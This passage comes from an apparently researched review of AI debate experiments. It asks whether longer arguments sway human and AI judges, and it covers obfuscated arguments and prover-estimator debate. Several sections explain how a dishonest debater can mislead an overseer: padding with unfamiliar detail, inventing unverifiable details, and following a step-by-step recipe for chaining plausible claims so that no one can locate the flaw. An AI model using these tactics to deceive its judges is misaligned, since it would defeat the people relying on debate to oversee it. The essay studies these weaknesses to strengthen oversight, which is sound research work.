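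Longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues paired each correct answer a participant had judged with each incorrect one, and calculated the share of pairs in which the participant had more confidence in the correct answer. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reason given. That difference may be chance, since the data were about four times as probable if there was no true difference as if there was one.

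This experiment included right and wrong answers at every length, so the score would have gone up if long explanations had raised confidence mainly in right answers. But participants judged one answer at a time. Someone who becomes more confident in a wrong answer after reading 115 words about it might still reject it if she could also read a good short argument for the right one.

The versions also differed in more than length. One question asked what two carts have in common after one hits the other and sticks to it. The answer is velocity. The short, confident explanation gave a false reason, that velocity is conserved in collisions (momentum is). The long one correctly explained that carts stuck together must move at the same velocity, so anyone who knew some physics had good reason to trust it more. The researchers told the model to use as few words as possible for the short explanations,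 which may have made some of them worse.

The score was about 0.6 for another 122 people, who read the models' default explanations. It was probably lower in the experiment on length because the researchers added "I am sure" or "I am not sure" to answers regardless of how confident the model was. A model's internal confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer, distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better, with a score of about 0.75 to 0.78. People's estimates improved when the researchers kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match that confidence, so a few accurate words about uncertainty helped readers more than a hundred words of explanation.

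Better estimates did not lead to better choices, however. Participants in the multiple-choice experiments also chose an answer after reading the model's, and they agreed with it 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. They knew too little to correct the model, which makes them a reasonable stand-in for a debate judge.

### More of a machine's reasoning

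Longer explanations can contain more reasons, or they can repeat what the reader already knows. In *Explainable agency*, Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024) compared explanations that included different parts of a machine's reasoning. Their system, Consensus, uses logical rules to detect events such as illegal fishing, and records every step. The researchers wrote three procedures for shortening that record. One removes restated facts and trivial logical steps, another removes the general rules that connect facts to conclusions, and the third removes background knowledge.

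Participants saw a prediction with a simpler and a more complex explanation side by side. They rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on whether it was satisfying, complete, trustworthy and detailed enough, and whether it made the prediction easy to understand. The researchers recruited 123 online workers and analysed the ratings of 111, each of whom had seen six pairs. They measured complexity by the number of causes, as Pacer and Lombrozo do with node simplicity.

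The more complex explanation generally got higher ratings, as with the Reddit answers. But the full record did not do reliably better than the version without the restated facts and trivial steps, and 65% of the people who compared those two said the longer one added no helpful information. People also didn't reliably prefer an explanation of a heatwave prediction that included the fact that 35 degrees is more than 24 or 25. They often liked the general rules. One of five defence experts who also took part valued the system's definition of "illegal fishing activities", which can apply even when no fish are caught.

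Blom and colleagues conclude that people prefer complexity only up to a point. The ratings don't quite support this, because finding no difference between the fullest explanation and the next fullest doesn't show that people disliked the fullest. The researchers also used a lenient significance threshold (0.1) across many comparisons. The comments do show that readers noticed repetition and obvious facts when they saw two versions together. Steyvers's participants saw only one version of each explanation, so they had less chance to notice padding.

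Both explanations in a pair supported the same prediction, none of the predictions were false, and the extra steps were part of the system's actual reasoning. The study also discusses earlier work by Bechlivanidis and colleagues, in which people did not rate explanations lower for including details irrelevant to the outcome. Perhaps people recognize obvious facts more easily than irrelevant ones. If so, a writer who wants to make a weak answer look thorough would do better to add unfamiliar details than familiar ones, much as irrelevant neuroscience raises ratings among people who can't evaluate it.

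### AI judges and longer arguments

Debate could require far more verdicts than people have time to give, so researchers also use AI systems as judges. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that their AI judges favoured longer arguments, even lower-quality ones.

The researchers discovered the problem while trying to improve the debaters. When one model criticised an argument and another rewrote it, the new version won more debates, but it was also much longer, so they couldn't tell whether it was any better. They then held a tournament in which they told Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo to write arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words. GPT-4-Turbo judged debates over 291 questions, and longer arguments led to higher ratings.

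The ratings were Elo ratings, a system from chess. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, then

chance that debater 1 wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

A debater rated 100 points above its opponent wins about 64% of their debates. Each debater argued for both correct and incorrect answers, and its rating combined the results.

Combining them hides the result that matters most here. The table uses invented figures to show how often each of two judges with the same preference for longer arguments picks the true answer.

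| Length of the arguments | Judge A picks the true answer | Judge B picks the true answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both short | 80% | 80% |
| True side long, false side short | 90% | 80% |
| True side short, false side long | 70% | 60% |
| Both long | 80% | 60% |

When the lengths differ, the longer side wins 60% of the time with either judge (the average of 90% and 30% for Judge A, and of 80% and 40% for Judge B). Length helps both sides equally with Judge A, so its accuracy doesn't change when both sides write more. With Judge B, length helps only the false side, so accuracy drops by 20 points. Khan and colleagues describe their judge as preferring length to truthfulness, but a combined rating can't show whether their judge is more like Judge A or Judge B.

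To stop length from deciding debates, researchers asked for arguments of 100 words and rejected any with fewer than 70 or more than 150. Another option for a ranking is to let debaters write as much as they like and adjust the scores statistically for length. But good arguments are sometimes longer for good reasons, and the adjustment would take away some of the credit they deserve. A word limit similarly disadvantages any true answer that needs more than 150 words to defend.

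The tournament tested only one judge, which is now an old model. Khan and colleagues did not run a similar test with human judges, so the result doesn't show whether people share the preference.

### Debates with a limit on length

The two best-known experiments on whether debate helps judges find the truth both limited how much each side could write. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people debated questions about science fiction stories that the judge had not read. One debater argued for the correct answer and the other for the incorrect one. Each could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the judge knew to be genuine.

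For comparison, other judges questioned a single expert, called a consultant, who argued for the correct answer half the time. The consultant could write twice as much per turn, so the judge could receive as much text as in a debate. Khan and colleagues used the same kind of story and question, with language models as debaters and consultants. They ran three rounds and allowed debaters 150 words per argument and consultants 300.

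| Experiment | Who argued | Who judged | Accuracy with a debate | Accuracy with a consultant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | Language models | People | 88% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | Language models | GPT-4-Turbo | 76% | 54% |

Without any help, Khan's human judges were right 60% of the time and the AI judge was right 48% of the time. The debates clearly helped, and reading both sides usually helped more than questioning one expert. Khan and colleagues also found that debaters were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer, and that this advantage grew as the debaters became more persuasive overall.

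We can't learn from these accuracy figures how judges treat a short true answer paired with a long false one, because such pairs hardly ever occurred. In the debates between people, the two sides together wrote an average of 1,319 characters per round out of a possible 1,500, so in an average round they differed by at most 181 characters, or about 30 words. Khan's debaters could differ by up to 80 words, since the limits ran from 70 to 150, but Khan and colleagues did not analyse the verdicts by which side had written more.

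The judges in the earlier experiment did control the total length, because they chose when to stop. Michael and colleagues scored them with

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is how many times she asked for another round. A judge who would otherwise give the correct answer 80% needed another round to raise that to about 83% to make it worthwhile. Debates averaged 2.7 rounds and consultancies 4.

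Michael and colleagues recorded what went wrong in the roughly 24 debates between people in which the judge chose wrongly. A debate could have more than one problem. In 46% of them, the honest debater left out important evidence, and in 38% the judge missed a clear argument that the honest debater had made. In 25% the judge stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. Only one debate (4%) was confusing even to an attentive judge. The researchers attributed 13% to judges relying on superficial features of how the honest debater argued and 8% to rhetoric and style, but had no category for length. With limits this tight, a debater would have struggled to mislead anyone by writing too much.

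More text did not help AI judges in the same way. When Khan and colleagues extended debates to as many as six rounds, or up to 1,800 words, their AI judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. GPT-3.5-Turbo became much less accurate after two rounds, while GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy stayed about the same. Both sides' arguments get longer together, so this doesn't test whether judges favour the longer side. But accuracy should not fall if extra rounds help true and false answers equally. The researchers suggest that the incorrect debater becomes more persuasive to AI judges as a debate goes on. Alternatively, weak judges may lose track of long transcripts.

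The content of a debate matters as well as its length. Khan and colleagues compared debates containing only quotations from the story, only arguments, or both. The AI judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. A computer program had checked the quotations against the story, so a debater could choose misleading ones but could not invent them. In free text, the side defending the wrong answer could make up details that the judge had no way to check. The researchers expect that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could tell a different story in which the wrong answer is right.

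Genuine quotations don't guarantee a true answer. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, human consultants quoted more of the story per round than the two debaters did together (402 characters against 362), yet the consultants' judges were less accurate than the debaters' judges. Consultants arguing for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. They could quote real passages and leave out the one that mattered, because they had no opponent to supply it.

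### Debate experiments since 2025

Later experiments have added new kinds of questions and judges, but they don't isolate the effect of length either. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), judges assessed the truth of disputed factual claims, and every type of judge was again more accurate after debate than after consultancy. AI judges given a human persona were the most accurate, at up to 78.5%, compared with about 70% for AI judges without one. The gain from debate shows the value of having an opponent rather than the effect of longer arguments.

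*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used both human and AI judges. Debaters had three rounds and a word limit. They were told to combine logical reasoning with persuasive rhetoric and to leave out closing summaries, a common way to lengthen an argument without adding to it.

Some experiments can't measure judges' accuracy. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) used only AI judges to compare how well models argue for positions they agree and disagree with. Its questions were subjective, so there was no correct verdict to compare the judges' choices with.

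The same problem affects *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (2025), although it does report the AI judge's reasons. In 20 simulated policy debates, a Gemini model compared the system's arguments with ones that people had written, and chose the system 17 times. It often cited the quality and density of the system's evidence, and how thoroughly the system had answered each of the other side's points. Those are sensible things to reward if the evidence is sound, but they are also what a long, detailed argument tends to look like, and neither side of a policy question is simply true. An AI judge's explanation may also leave out what influenced the verdict. The AI judge in Khan's tournament consistently favoured longer arguments, whatever reasons it might have given.

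No debate experiment described here varies truth and length independently. To do that, researchers would have to fill all four rows of the invented table above, using the same questions throughout and controlling the length of the arguments. The study by Liu and colleagues came closest with human judges, but it analysed padding together with other devices, so padding alone may have had a large effect or none.

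### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

A false argument can benefit from its size even if the judge has no preference for long answers. Barnes and Christiano reported this problem in *Debate update* (2020), after running debates on physics questions with human debaters and judges. Each side broke its claim into smaller claims, the debate moved to one of those, and the process repeated until the judge could rule on something simple. Barnes and Christiano hoped this would let the judge trust a huge argument after checking only a small part of it.

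Debate works if the honest debater can steer it to the flaw in a false argument. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often build an "obfuscated argument", whose flaw neither side can locate. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but the honest one can only say that any particular step has a small chance of being the mistake.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with a debate about whether RSA-2048, a number more than 600 digits long, has any prime factors. The honest debater can show that it does with a quick mathematical test, which proves that factors exist without finding them. The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't reliably say which without being able to factor the number, which nobody has done. Barnes and Christiano don't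 think this example would really defeat a debate, since the honest debater could explain why the test is easier to check than the claim about factors. They found it harder to distinguish the two sides' arguments in the physics cases.

In those cases, a dishonest debater can follow their recipe without knowing where the mistake is. The debater picks a relevant claim that is probably true if the wrong answer is right, and has about an even chance of being true if it isn't. The claim should sound like something an honest person would say, and be substantial enough that it would support the wrong answer if the claim happened to be false. The debater argues for that claim, then repeats the process. Eventually some of the claims will probably be false, and together they can support almost anything.

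A judge who checks steps at random will rarely find a single mistake in a long argument. If one of 1,000 steps is wrong and she checks 20, she has a 2% chance of finding the mistake. The other 98% of the time, every step she checks is correct, as it would be in an honest argument.

A judge can't distrust an argument just because it is long, since honest arguments can be just as long. Barnes and Christiano give two honest arguments about physics that already had 20 to 30 claims when less than half of their structure was filled in. Many of those claims had to be true together, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a claim to favour the honest side. If a conclusion depends on 30 independent claims and each has a 99% chance of being true, there is only about a 74% chance that all of them are true.

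Honest arguments can grow long because experts use concepts that other people don't have. A physicist may see the answer at once, but justifying each shortcut to a layperson can take dozens of steps. Similarly, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a computation may be short in a form that an AI system can check but take far too many steps to write out in a form that a person can judge.

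Size here means the number of claims that a conclusion depends on. The judge may read only a few of them, so the problem can arise even if she doesn't find long texts convincing. A judge who likes detail would be too ready to accept both the honest and the obfuscated argument, while one who prefers fewer causes or steps, as people diagnosing aliens do, would be too ready to reject both, so neither preference would help her tell them apart. Barnes and Christiano also found it less clear how useful obfuscated arguments are in ordinary, unstructured debates, where a dishonest debater can already be vague or change the subject.

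### Estimating the chance of a flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules under which the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. One AI system, the prover, answers the question and breaks its argument into smaller claims. Another, the estimator, states how probable each claim is. The prover then picks a claim, says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and breaks that claim down the same way. A person judges only the claims in the last round.

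In each round, the prover gains if the estimator's probabilities turn out to be wrong in the direction it named, and loses if they are wrong in the other direction. Suppose that the prover's argument for a false answer needs ten claims to be true, that exactly one is false, and that neither system knows which. The estimator can give each claim a 90% chance of being true while denying that all ten are. If the prover picks one and says that 90% is too low, it has a 90% chance of being right and gaining 0.1, and a 10% chance of being wrong and losing 0.9. On average it gains

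0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Saying that 90% is too high also gains nothing on average. In ordinary structured debate, the dishonest side benefits from a flaw that nobody can find, but here it benefits only if it knows something the estimator doesn't.

The guarantees depend on assumptions about the prover and the argument. An honest prover must be able to answer correctly any smaller claim that could come up. Its argument must also be stable, meaning that small changes in how probable the claims are must not have a large effect on the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define this with a number ρ. If each claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, then

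chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

In their example, two thirds of studies support a drug, and the question is whether most do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. An argument that needs all ten of its claims to be true is less stable. If each claim has a 1% chance of being wrong, and no two are ever wrong together, the conclusion fails 10% of the time, so ρ is 10.

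The reward guaranteed to an honest prover is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the argument, or how many times the debate breaks claims into smaller ones. This reward shrinks quickly as ρ rises. At a depth of 3, it is 1/256 when ρ is 4 and 1/10,000 when ρ is 10. The method also takes much less work than checking the entire argument only when ρ is much smaller than the number of claims at each step. It therefore works best for conclusions with many overlapping pieces of evidence, and poorly for long proofs in which every step has to be right.

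The estimator can defeat a false argument, even an unstable one, using only somewhat more computation than the prover. But if the only arguments for a true answer are unstable, the prover loses, because the rules can't distinguish those arguments from obfuscated ones. Barnes and Christiano's long honest arguments about physics could well be unstable. Nobody yet knows how many important questions have stable arguments that an AI system could find.

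These results are mathematical, and the July 2026 revision of the paper fixes an error in the main theorem that came from how an earlier version defined stability. The proof assumes the human judges the final claim correctly. That claim should be small, so a judge has much less text to be impressed by than in an ordinary debate. But if she still tends to favour whichever side gives more detail, the guarantee no longer holds.
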